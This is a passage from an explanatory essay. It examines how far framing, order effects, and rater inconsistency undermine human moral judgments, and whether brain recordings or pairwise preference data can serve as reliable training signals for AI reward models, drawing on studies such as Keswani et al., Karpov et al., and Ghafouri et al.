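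Framing had a similar effect whether lives were at stake (0.51) or not (0.43), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. That is a hard choice by most standards, so the pooled figure is very little help in judging whether a change of wording would affect people's views of a simple case, such as a man beating his dog.

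How researchers ask for a judgment can matter as much as how they describe the case. In six studies reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that which of two acts people judged more moral could change when the researchers asked in a different but equivalent way.

### How many judgments survive?

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that most moral judgments would survive a change of frame, even where framing has a statistically significant effect. In one study she cites, participants judged a man's lie about a defect in the car he was selling, both when the buyer was a stranger and when she was a friend. Among those who read the stranger version first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She infers that order determined the judgment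 of 22% of people and that the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order. Across all the significant effects she could find, the proportion unaffected averaged about 80%.

McDonald and colleagues object that comparing two separate groups cannot show how many people would change their answer if the order were different. In the Nick and Kathy case, at least 22% would, but the true figure could be higher because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Up to 34% of people could say yes in the first order and no in the second, and up to 12% could do the reverse, so the proportion could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Demaree-Cotton's 78% is therefore the most optimistic figure compatible with the data. It is probably close, since there is no obvious reason why many people would react in reverse, but only an experiment that shows both versions to the same people can settle the question.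 Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran such an experiment on four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that it strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Another problem is that Demaree-Cotton's figure of "80% reliable" estimates how stable these judgments are when the frame changes, which only puts a ceiling on their accuracy. Suppose the frame determines the answer for 20% of people, and people meet each version equally often. Those 20% get the case wrong in one of the two versions, so the overall error rate is at least 10%. The other 80% give the same answer both times, but they may be wrong both times. In ordinary life, several frames may also act at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, at least one would do so 49% of the time. Demaree-Cotton discusses this worry and replies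 that nobody had yet tested how frames combine.

She suggests that experimenters have mostly tested judgments that are easy to shift. Research outside ethics has found that framing has less effect, or none, when people hold strong attitudes, feel personally involved or face an extreme example instead of a middling one. Trolley problems are strange and have no obvious answer, so people's attitudes to them are likely to be weak. She expects everyday judgments about clear wrongs to be harder to shift, but says this needs testing.

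The trolley experiments give this some support. In one study she cites, 94% of people accepted hitting the switch when they read that case before the footbridge, but only 78% did when they read it after. The order barely changed how many accepted pushing the stranger (46% and 48%). But the footbridge is not a simple case, since five lives count in favour of pushing and opinion was almost evenly split. Evidently a judgment can stay the same when the cases are reordered because people feel strongly about it, even when serious considerations conflict.

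Framing may also weaken a judgment without reversing it. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this is a problem for moral philosophy too, because philosophers often give strong intuitions more weight than weak ones.

### Do experts do better?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected the judgments of philosophers who specialize in ethics about as much as it affected those of the comparison groups. These philosophers have met the standard dilemmas many times, so the result suggests that unfamiliarity is not the only thing that makes hard cases hard.

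One pair of cases compared snatching a life vest from a drowning man with not giving him your own. In figures Demaree-Cotton collects from this study, 38% of ethics specialists called the two equally good or bad when they read about the snatching first, and 17% did when they read about it second. For non-academics, the figures were 44% and 33%. Order also influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed, as noted in the discussion of the doctrine of double effect.

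Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether training and reflection reduce these effects. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used trolley problems and versions of the disease problem, which most philosophers would recognize. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Neither training in philosophy nor the instructions to reflect reduced the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, shifted as much as anyone else. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed that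 order affects experts' judgments.

This raises doubts about Greene's advice to rely on slow reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, since slowing down didn't help and the problems were familiar. But a 15-second pause is much shorter than the months a philosopher may spend on an article, with colleagues looking for mistakes. Experience with trolley problems also lacks the feedback that chess players get from losing games, because nobody finds out whether their answers were correct.

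Some differences between two versions of a case are more than framing. In one experiment, a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Non-philosophers were more likely to say that the traveller was obliged to shoot when the story was about "Jim" (53%) than when it was about "you" (19%), while philosophers showed the reverse pattern (9% for Jim and 36% for "you"). The researchers treated the differences as a bias, but Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because a reader knows a good deal about her own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's.

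### Can people tell which judgments are stable?

If people could recognize their own unstable judgments, they could set them aside. In a 2010 study, Jennifer Wright gave people short cases in varying order and asked how confident they were in their verdicts. Several of the cases were about what counts as knowledge rather than what is right. Verdicts on clear cases tended to stay the same, while those that changed with the order tended to be ones people felt less sure about. Wright concluded that people have some awareness of which of their intuitions are stable.

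Wright compared cases that varied in clarity, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared people judging the same difficult cases. This difference may explain why their findings seem to conflict. A philosopher may well be surer about torturing a child than about turning a trolley, but if she feels sure about the trolley, it doesn't follow that her judgment is steadier than that of a colleague who has doubts. Confidence therefore seems to show fairly well which questions people find easy, but it is a poor guide to whose judgments are dependable on the hard ones.

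### Stable, shared and wrong

Everything so far concerns whether people give the same answer, but people have sometimes given the same wrong answer for centuries. Many free citizens of ancient Athens, like the Liverpool merchants in the earlier example, thought slavery was acceptable. If someone had asked them every week for a year, most would probably have said so every time, without hesitating and regardless of the wording, so their judgments would have scored very well on every test in this literature.

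Whether a case seems simple depends on which considerations a person takes into account. Someone who gives no weight to the suffering of enslaved people, for example, will see little conflict in buying them and won't think of slavery as a hard case. People can therefore find a case easy because they have understood it or because they have left something out, and their judgments could be equally stable and quick either way.

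The agreement was also less impressive than it looked, because nobody had asked the slaves, and a survey that included them would have found fierce disagreement. This suggests a practical test of whether the people harmed by a practice also judge it permissible. Their agreement doesn't prove the judgment correct, since people can come to accept their own mistreatment, but their disagreement is a good reason to reexamine it.

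Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much a shared prejudice can affect a majority's reliability. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. To know which situation we are in, we need a view about what caused the judgments, and usually some moral views as well.

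There are still reasons to expect people to be more accurate in simple cases. When considerations conflict, a person can recognize all of them and still weigh them wrongly, which can't happen when there is only one. People also disagreed and changed their minds about kidney choices like the hard pair above, so many of their answers must be mistaken unless the two patients' claims are equal. There is no such evidence against the judgment that it is wrong to torture a child for fun.

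Simple judgments also helped to correct the error about slavery. The British abolitionists' best-known image, from 1787, showed a man kneeling in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" With it, they asked people to apply what they already believed about cruelty to someone they had been leaving out. Defenders of the trade replied with complicated arguments about commerce and national interest. This is one example, and someone could find others in which a simple judgment, such as disgust at an unfamiliar way of life, held back reform. But the case of slavery suggests that simple judgments about obvious harm are worth trusting when people have considered everyone who is harmed.

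### Huemer's case for abstract principles

In 2008, the philosopher Michael Huemer drew a different lesson from past moral errors. He thinks people can know moral truths by intuition, but culture, self-interest, emotion and evolution have distorted many of their intuitions. He therefore recommends trusting the intuitions that these influences are least likely to have distorted.

Huemer thinks intuitions about particular cases, such as pushing the stranger off the footbridge, are especially open to influence from emotion. Moderately general rules, such as that parents have special duties to their own children, may just reflect what a culture teaches or what evolution favoured. He puts more trust in some very abstract intuitions that he calls formal, which restrict how moral evaluations can fit together without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. One is that "better than" is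 transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Another is that two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect can't differ in value. It is hard to see how believing that "better than" is transitive could serve a slaveholder's interests, or how it would have helped anyone's ancestors have more children.

Formal principles can also reveal errors when we don't know the right answer. If a participant in the kidney study prefers patient A to B, B to C and C to A, transitivity implies that at least one of those preferences is mistaken, regardless of who deserves the kidney.

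One difficulty with Huemer's proposal is that formal principles rule out very few moral views. A slaveholder can rank outcomes transitively while giving no weight to slaves. To show that he is wrong, we need a principle with some content, such as that suffering is bad whoever suffers. Most people find such principles convincing at least partly because of particular cases.

Abstract intuitions can also go wrong, because people may accept a generalization after thinking of only a few typical examples. Huemer recognizes this danger, and mathematics shows how serious it can be. Around 1900, many logicians found it obvious that for any property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. The principle was abstract, and nobody had an emotional or financial stake in it. Bertrand Russell refuted it with a particular case, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set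 is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have raised similar doubts about transitivity. They imagine a long series of lives that begins with a year of agony. In each later life, the pain is slightly milder but lasts many times as long, and each life seems worse than the one before. The series ends with a mild ache that lasts an enormous number of years. Most people think the ache is better than the year of agony, but if each step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the ache is worse. Temkin and Rachels take this as evidence that "better than" isn't transitive. Someone who follows Huemer would keep transitivity and conclude that people misjudge either one of the steps or the comparison between the ends, perhaps because nobody can imagine so many years.

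That reply is reasonable, since people are bad at imagining large numbers. But it relies on a reason to distrust one particular judgment, and a reason of that kind could count equally against an abstract judgment or a concrete one. The experiments don't show a general advantage for abstract judgments either. Rehren found that people's judgments about general moral statements were no more stable than their judgments about dilemmas. The order in which philosophers saw cases also changed which principles they endorsed. Huemer could fairly answer that those statements and principles were mostly at the middle level of generality that he distrusts. Researchers would have to test principles such as transitivity in the same way to find out whether people hold them more steadily, and even steadily held principles could be false.

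## Can brain recordings replace or improve human feedback in training AI?

When a rater compares two chatbot answers about whether Maria's physiotherapist acted wrongly, the company collects a single click, which doesn't show whether the rater was certain, torn or distracted. People choosing between kidney patients often reversed their choices within two weeks, so one click on a hard case can misrepresent the rater's own view. Some researchers therefore propose recording raters' brain activity while they judge and training AI systems on the recordings, either alongside the stated verdicts or instead of them.

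### Training on the rater's brain

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes training AI on information that brain recordings contain but people's observable actions do not, such as how confident a rater was or which alternatives she considered. AI companies train chatbots on observable actions, including the text people write and the ratings they give. Donoso treats these actions as part of what happens in the brain, because brain activity produces all voluntary actions. Instruments can record only part of what happens there. Researchers can already reconstruct some words from brain recordings, but it would be absurd to scan people to recover text they could have typed.

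Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain and suggests several ways to use the recordings:

- treat brain signals of value as preferences, and train the reward model on them directly;
- lower the score of answers that provoke negative feelings;
- give a rating more weight when the rater's brain activity suggests that she was confident;
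- train the reward model to predict brain signals as well as ratings, in the hope of making it more robust.

These are ideas for experiments, and most rely on reverse inference, such as taking activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a sign that a rater values an answer. Donoso acknowledges that such inferences are not straightforward but expects better methods to improve them.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, give a different reason for training on brain data. They hope it would make an AI system represent situations more as people do, so that it could learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. Suppose a system learns from labelled stories that acts involving knives are usually wrong. If none of the stories mentions surgery, the labels alone can't correct this shortcut, and the system may misjudge a surgeon. But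 people's brain activity differs between stories of intended and accidental harm, so training the system to predict that activity too would encourage it to track what the agent intended.

Mineault and colleagues also ask whether humans are a safe model to copy. They note that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and therefore recommend copying only selected properties, such as the ability to cooperate. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which properties are worth copying, and we can't tell from a recording of a loyal soldier's brain whether his loyalty is a virtue in the circumstances.

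### Copying the brain's reward system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, one of Mineault's co-authors, have explored a different use of neuroscience. They are interested in the brain's own sources of reward rather than the brain activity of people rating a chatbot's answers.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns over a person's life to do nearly everything it does. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains responses that evolution built in and supplies the rewards from which the cortex learns. On this view, a child is born with circuits that make some things feel good or bad, perhaps including other people's approval and distress, but has to learn that hitting is wrong. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how the circuits behind human social instincts compute their rewards,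 so that engineers could write something similar for an AI system. Marblestone and two colleagues argued in 2016 that many objectives guide the brain's learning, and that these differ between areas and change as a person develops.

Mineault and colleagues list fine-tuning AI on brain data and inferring the brain's reward functions as separate projects. They would also fail in different ways. A system trained on the brains of Liverpool slave merchants would probably absorb their opinions about slavery. A system with a copy of their innate reward circuits would not start with those opinions, but it might acquire them from its surroundings, as the merchants presumably did. The abolitionists had much the same circuits, so the circuits can't explain why one group was right and the other wrong.

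Engineers who copied the circuits would therefore also have to choose the system's upbringing. They would probably include compassion and leave out spite, and they might argue about the desire for status, which makes people both generous and cruel. They can't yet copy any of these traits reliably, because neuroscientists don't understand the circuits in enough detail.

### A test on moral judgments

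In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested whether brain scans could improve an AI system's moral judgments. They knew of no earlier attempt. They used Koster-Hale and colleagues' scans of people reading about intentional and accidental wrongs, and the part of the ETHICS benchmark that tests commonsense moral judgments about short written scenarios.

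The researchers started with four language models already trained on large amounts of text. They gave each model one new output that labels an ETHICS scenario and 1,024 others that predict activity across the brain of someone reading a story. Training on either task changes the same internal connections. The researchers hoped that learning to predict the scans would lead a model to represent moral stories more as people do, and so to label the ETHICS scenarios more accurately.

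Karpov and colleagues also calculated a "brain score" for three of the models. They used each model's internal activity to predict the scans, then correlated the predictions with scans they had held back. The table gives the average brain scores and the average accuracy on the standard ETHICS test, where guessing should get about half the answers right.

| Model | Parameters, in millions | Accuracy after ETHICS only (runs) | Accuracy after ETHICS and scans (runs) | Brain score before either | Brain score after both |
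|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 | 58.3% (7) | 57.0% (35) | Not reported | Not reported |
| BERT-large | 333 | 59.2% (16) | 62.0% (28) | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 79.0% (18) | 80.6% (4) | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 864 | 64.1% (3) | 52.9% (9) | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Karpov and colleagues say that their attempt failed. Adding the scans did not consistently improve accuracy or make the models noticeably more brain-like. The largest gain in brain score was 0.002, while the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1.

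Training was erratic, which the averages don't show. DeBERTa's three runs on ETHICS alone averaged 64.1%, but the best reached 92.3%, so the other two must have averaged 50%. The model learned the task very well in one run and learned nothing in the other two. With the scans, the best of nine runs reached 70.0% and the other eight averaged about 51%. The scans may have made training harder, but even if they made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the single very successful run would be among the three without scans. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether scans help or harm a model that has trained properly.

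The models were also small text classifiers that came out between 2018 and 2021. A current chatbot is far larger and might be able to use information in the scans that these models couldn't. But it has also learned so much about human moral opinion from text that the scans might have less to add.

Brain data were also scarce. Each volunteer read only a few dozen stories, while the ETHICS benchmark contains thousands of scenarios. Scanning more people on the same stories would reduce the noise in the recordings, but it wouldn't give the model any new moral situations.

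Karpov and colleagues used visual areas of the brain as a control because they didn't expect training on moral material to raise the scores there. The models' brain scores were no better in the areas associated with moral reasoning than in the visual areas, possibly because the scores had little to do with morality. But the visual areas were a weak control. The volunteers were reading from a screen, so their visual areas responded to the text. A language model could predict some of that response from simple properties such as the amount of text. If these properties also drove the scores elsewhere in the brain, the scores were a poor measure of what the researchers wanted to change.

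A more informative experiment would be to train one copy of a model on the scans and another on the wrongness ratings that the same volunteers gave in the scanner. If both improved equally, the ratings would be enough. Even if the copy trained on scans did better, a higher ETHICS score would only mean that its answers more often matched the judgments of the people who labelled the scenarios.

### Film reviews and video games

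Researchers have had somewhat more success outside morality, where they can choose tasks with clear answers. In *Cognitive Feedback* (2025), Harada and Oseki trained a language model on preferences inferred partly from EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. Eye tracking showed which word a reader was looking at, so each word had its own EEG measurements.

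Harada and Oseki created pairs of sentences and used their published sentiment labels to decide which was preferred, because the recordings didn't include any choices between sentences. They counted a positive sentence as preferred to a neutral or negative one, then trained a decoder to pick the preferred sentence of each pair. With the text alone, the decoder was right 79.3% of the time. Adding the EEG raised this to 82.9%, while adding random numbers instead lowered it to 75.4%. In a second version of the decoder, the figures were 79.1%, 81.6% and 77.4%.

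The EEG therefore contributed about three percentage points, and the decoder got most of its answers right from the review's text. The labels also described the sentences rather than the 12 readers' preferences, so a reader who enjoyed a harsh review would be counted as preferring the glowing one.

Harada and Oseki used the decoder's choices to train a second language model to write positive reviews. This model did about as well as one trained on human ratings, although human ratings were available for only 47 of the sentences. It also did about as well as one trained on the text-only decoder's choices, so the advantage of EEG had mostly disappeared by the end. The model did learn to write positively. For example, given the start of a review in which the reviewer asked whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something, it continued with "Absolutely!" and praised the film.

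The paper presents EEG as a way to avoid explicit labelling, but the researchers first needed labelled sentences to train the decoder. They also divided the data by sentence and not by reader, so they didn't test whether the decoder would work for anyone other than the twelve readers in the study.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested this using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow at the front of the brain. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the game Flappy Bird. While people watched, the computer sometimes made the arm, lander or bird perform badly, and the researchers tried to detect the bad performance from the viewers' fNIRS recordings.

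The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of detected failures that were real with the share of real failures that were detected. With two levels of performance, guessing would score 0.50. Decoders trained on other data from the same people averaged 0.67. Decoders tested on new people scored between 0.44 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing overall. After further training on a fifth of the new person's data, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The paper describes this as an improvement of nearly 17%, but the average gain was about 0.06.

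Even 0.67 may overstate how well the decoders work. They analysed windows of five to seven seconds that began only one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If the researchers assigned windows to training and testing at random, a decoder could do well partly because its test data overlapped with its training data.

Santaniello and colleagues did not train the robot or the game players on the brain signals, so their study covers only the decoding that would have to come before such training. The computer also already had a measure of how well each player was performing, which made the experiment easy to score but meant that the brain data were unnecessary for the task.

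In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a test closer to ordinary chatbot training, 21 people compared pairs of answers from AI systems that work with images and text. Their EEG carried some information about which answer they preferred, and it predicted their preferences better than random noise did. But adding the EEG to existing reward models did not yet improve the models' predictions.

Beating random noise is a weak test because noise can make a decoder worse, as it did for the film reviews, and real EEG could beat it just by doing less damage. A company with a working reward model needs to know whether adding EEG improves it. EEG improved the results by a few points for film reviews but didn't improve them for image-and-text answers.

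### Surprise at the wheel

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, went further and used brain data in the reward for a simulated self-driving car. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality while wearing an EEG cap, and analysed data from 20 after excluding those who got motion sickness or didn't engage with the task. The drivers followed a car that braked without warning. Unexpected events typically produce a positive peak in the EEG about 300 to 500 milliseconds later, and the size of this peak correlated with the drivers' reaction times.

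The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict from the road scene whether a driver would have a strong brain response, so that nobody has to wear an EEG cap while the car practises. The car's reward included penalties for collisions and for standing idle, a term for its distance from the car in front, and a penalty that grew with the predicted probability of a strong brain response. Zhuang and colleagues report that the brain-based penalty improved collision avoidance.

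This is the best evidence so far that brain data can be useful in training, and it suggests when. Drivers are surprised by much the same things that cause crashes, and engineers can count the crashes to check whether the signal helps. Moral surprise is much less trustworthy. In 1950, many people would have reacted strongly to a photograph of a woman performing surgery. A system that learned to avoid whatever produced that reaction would have learned their prejudice, and engineers would have had nothing like a crash count to reveal the mistake.

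### What a recording could add to a verdict

A recording could be useful even if it says nothing about whether a verdict is correct. Suppose a rater makes 1,000 comparisons. In 800 of them she pays attention, and her click matches her settled view 95% of the time. In the other 200 her mind wanders, and she clicks at random. Overall, 86% of her clicks match her settled view. Now suppose that an EEG detector catches 70% of the inattentive clicks and wrongly flags 10% of the attentive ones. Discarding everything it flags leaves 780 clicks, of which about 92% match. (The figures are invented, but lapses of attention are not. Santaniello and colleagues' participants called watching two of the games "boring".)

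Measuring raters' confidence and conflict could be useful in a similar way. If raters were torn between two answers about Maria's case, a reward model could score the answers nearly equally instead of treating a reluctant choice as a firm preference. A chatbot trained on those scores might learn to present the question as difficult.

But a company can get this information more cheaply by asking raters how sure they are, timing their answers or repeating some of the questions. In the kidney study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice on a controversial pair, so response time gives some sign of conflict. To justify using EEG, researchers would have to show that it is better than response time and stated confidence at predicting which answers a rater will later reverse.

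The case for recordings is stronger when a person can't easily give feedback. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) notes that some people have clear preferences but struggle to express them in language. The paper uses EEG to estimate whether a person is satisfied with an AI system's output. It then uses that estimate to adjust the output while the system is in use, rather than training the system on the recordings. For someone who can't speak or type, even a rough estimate of what they want may be much better than no estimate.

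Recordings might also reveal opinions that raters hide. A paid rater may choose the answer she thinks the company wants. If her recording showed a strong negative reaction to that answer, that would be a reason to ask her about it privately. Donoso notes that some valuation in the brain happens without voluntary action or intent, and argues that this gives brain data "a degree of objectivity and immediacy".

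An automatic reaction is harder to fake than a click, but it isn't necessarily a better moral guide. Suppose a rater grew up being told that gay relationships are disgusting and has decided over the years that there is nothing wrong with them. When she reads a story about two men who marry, a recording of her brain may still show disgust while she clicks "not wrong". If engineers trained a system on her disgust because it was more immediate, they would discard the judgment she had worked out since.

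### Errors the rater doesn't notice

Several earlier attempts to train machines on brain signals used the error-related potential, an EEG response to perceiving an error. This works reasonably well when a robot reaches for the wrong block, since most people can see which block is wrong. But serious moral errors are often ones that nobody involved perceives. A Liverpool merchant reading about a well-run slave voyage in 1750 would probably have shown no error response, because he would not have thought the voyage was wrong.

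Weighting the verdicts by confidence could make this worse. Suppose six merchants call the voyage permissible with a confidence of 0.9, and four doubters call it wrong with a confidence of 0.5 because everyone they know disagrees with them. With equal weights, 60% of the verdicts favour the voyage, but weighting by confidence raises that share to 5.4 / (5.4 + 2.0), or 73%. Weighting by confidence helps only when people are more confident about the things they get right, and the philosophers who felt sure of their views on trolley problems were swayed by the order of the cases as easily as anyone else.

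Recordings of the merchants' brains might contain traces of sympathy that the merchants ignored, as a defender of the proposal could point out, but the same recordings might also contain traces of greed, contempt and fear of losing money. A researcher who already knew which of these to amplify could just label the voyage as wrong.

### Cost, differences between people and privacy

Donoso expects that adding EEG to an ordinary rating session would raise its cost only marginally, but accepts that fMRI would cost more and be less comfortable, because raters would have to lie still in a scanner. fMRI would also be slow. Wasserman and colleagues allowed 22 seconds per story, and at that rate a scanner could record at most about 160 judgments an hour, so 100,000 would take more than 600 hours. Donoso therefore suggests saving brain data for the training steps where they would be most valuable,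 and cites the view that they are worth collecting only when they cost less than behavioural data or contain information that behaviour can't reveal.

Differences between people add to the cost. Santaniello and colleagues' decoders failed on new people and improved only slightly after some training on them, so a company might have to calibrate its equipment separately for every rater. That would require asking each rater for verdicts, which the recordings were supposed to replace. A company could recruit only people whose brains are easy to decode, but there is no reason to think they would have better moral judgment, and they might not represent everyone else.

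A recording also captures more than the rater has agreed to tell her employer. A signal used to clean data by detecting inattention could help a manager decide whom to dismiss. Donoso acknowledges that raters would need additional protections, but also suggests that companies might reuse brain data from people playing games with wearable devices. Donoso sees a further advantage in the possibility that future discoveries could unlock new signals in existing recordings. A rater who consents today therefore can't know what her recording could reveal in ten years.

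## How far can human moral judgments serve as a training signal for AI?

Developers still rely mainly on raters' stated judgments, because brain recordings have so far added little to them. A system trained on these judgments learns to predict what people choose. Whether it also becomes a good moral guide depends on the quality of those choices and on how well they extend to cases the raters weren't asked about.

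### From choices to scores

Reward models and the earlier study of kidney choices use the same formula to turn scores into probabilities. It comes from a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people have only compared in pairs. For a woman choosing which of two patients should get a kidney, researchers can build each score from the patient's features:

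ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + βₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ).

P(A) is the probability that she chooses patient A, A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight she gives that feature. The left side is 0 when she is equally likely to choose either patient.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) includes a choice between two patients who need a kidney. Patient A has waited seven years and patient B three, and A has a normal body weight while B is underweight. But B has two children and A has none, and B's body is less likely to reject the kidney (2% against 5%). They are alike in every other listed respect. Suppose a woman choosing between them gives weights (invented here) of 0.3 to each year of waiting, 0.2 to normal body weight, 0.6 to each child and −0.1 to each percentage point of rejection risk. Waiting time and body weight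 then favour A by 1.4, while children and rejection risk favour B by 1.5. The total for A is −0.1, so under a logistic model she chooses A about 48% of the time. If she came to care more about children and raised that weight to 0.9, the figure would fall to 33%.

Researchers can see a person's choices but not the weight she gives to each feature, so they infer the weights from the choices. Suppose she chooses between 100 pairs of patients who differ only by one year of waiting, and picks the patient who has waited longer in 60 of them. The best estimate of the weight she gives to a year of waiting is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. When many features vary at once, a computer searches for the weights that make her choices most probable. A chatbot's reward model does much the same, but with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of features, because nobody can list in advance all the features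 of a good answer.

This procedure does not test whether the weights are morally good. The formula also fits a man who gives every patient of another race a large negative weight, and if he is consistent, his choices will be easy to predict.

### The same pair a few days later

The formula also assumes that the weights stay the same. Keswani and colleagues tested this with a larger version of the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people often reversed hard choices. They invited participants to five sessions, spaced up to three days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session.

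The researchers designed those six pairs to vary in difficulty. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. On average, participants changed their answers to the same pair about 6–20% of the time, and their answers were significantly less stable on pairs with more trade-offs. Answers were also less stable among people whose choices seemed to depend on more features.

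Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. They grouped people by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether the weights inferred from each session were stable. Personal Bradley–Terry models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both ways than for the 147 who were stable in both. The gap was five points for a language model trained on everyone's choices, but that model did worse than the personal ones for all groups.

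Part of this gap is unavoidable. If a woman departs from her usual answer to a pair 20% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. But random slips at a constant rate would not explain why, for the most unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. The trend for the second session just missed statistical significance. Either these people's views were changing or they were becoming more careless.

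### Noise or a change of mind

An earlier simulation study, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes several reasons a person's choices can be inconsistent. The woman choosing between the two kidney patients might always use the same weights and waver only because the scores are close. Her weights might drift from day to day around an average. Or she might think about what the children would lose, raise that weight to 0.9 and keep it there.

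If she picks A on Monday and B on Thursday, any of these could explain it. More sessions would help to distinguish wavering from a lasting change, but a lasting change is not always a considered one. In the kidney experiment, about half of the 404 participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants might have been tired and saving effort, or might have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should probably train on the early answers in the first case and the later ones in the second, but the choices are the same either way. This is a practical version of a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved exists for behaviour in general.

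The difference also affects how developers should ask questions. In active learning, a computer saves raters' time by using the answers so far to pick the most informative next question. Some versions pick the pair of options that are closest in value according to the current model, and people waver most over such pairs. In the simulations, one such method, based on Bayesian statistics, still worked better than random questions when the simulated person wavered only over close calls. It lost that advantage when her weights varied a lot, or when they changed drastically and there were many features to learn.

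Even if a developer could identify every change of mind that came from careful thought, she would still have to judge whether each one was for the better. A juror who thinks hard about a case for a week may see through the prosecutor's rhetoric, or may talk himself into a prejudice.

### Mistakes that a vote corrects

Companies often ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five raters judge independently and each is right 86% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

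10(0.86)³(0.14)² + 5(0.86)⁴(0.14) + (0.86)⁵ = 0.98.

A majority vote can remove most of the raters' errors, but by Condorcet's theorem it makes errors more frequent when each rater is usually wrong. If five independent raters are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only about 41% of the time.

The independence of raters' errors matters as much as their individual accuracy. Suppose the five raters share a blind spot that makes them all wrong on 10% of questions, and each is right on 95.6% of the rest. Each rater is still right 86% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time. With 500 raters the figure would still be about 90%, and the company could not detect the problem from its data.

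Some evidence suggests that raters' inconsistencies do not simply cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of much the same request, for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful was reversed for 18.6% of the requests.

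The inconsistent raters may not have been too lenient. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and also has the highest possible average, so part of the pattern may come from the scale. The consistent raters could also have been consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters by consistency produces better reward models. Still, a company that treats inconsistency as random error should check whether it shifts the average rating in one direction.

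Some ratings do not express any view, moral or otherwise. In another dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where someone gave very different scores to the same exchange. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in another 14. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions do not show how common such ratings are in general.

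### Two early attempts

For years, researchers who wanted to teach or test machine morality left out most hard cases. For ETHICS, the 2020 benchmark that Karpov and colleagues used with brain scans, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues paid people to write short scenarios, asked others to label them again and discarded those that caused disagreement. They also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and kept only those on which voters overwhelmingly agreed.

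This made sense for a test that needed an answer key. But a perfect score only shows that a system matches people's judgments on cases where they hardly disagree, so we can infer little from it about how the system would judge Maria's physiotherapist.

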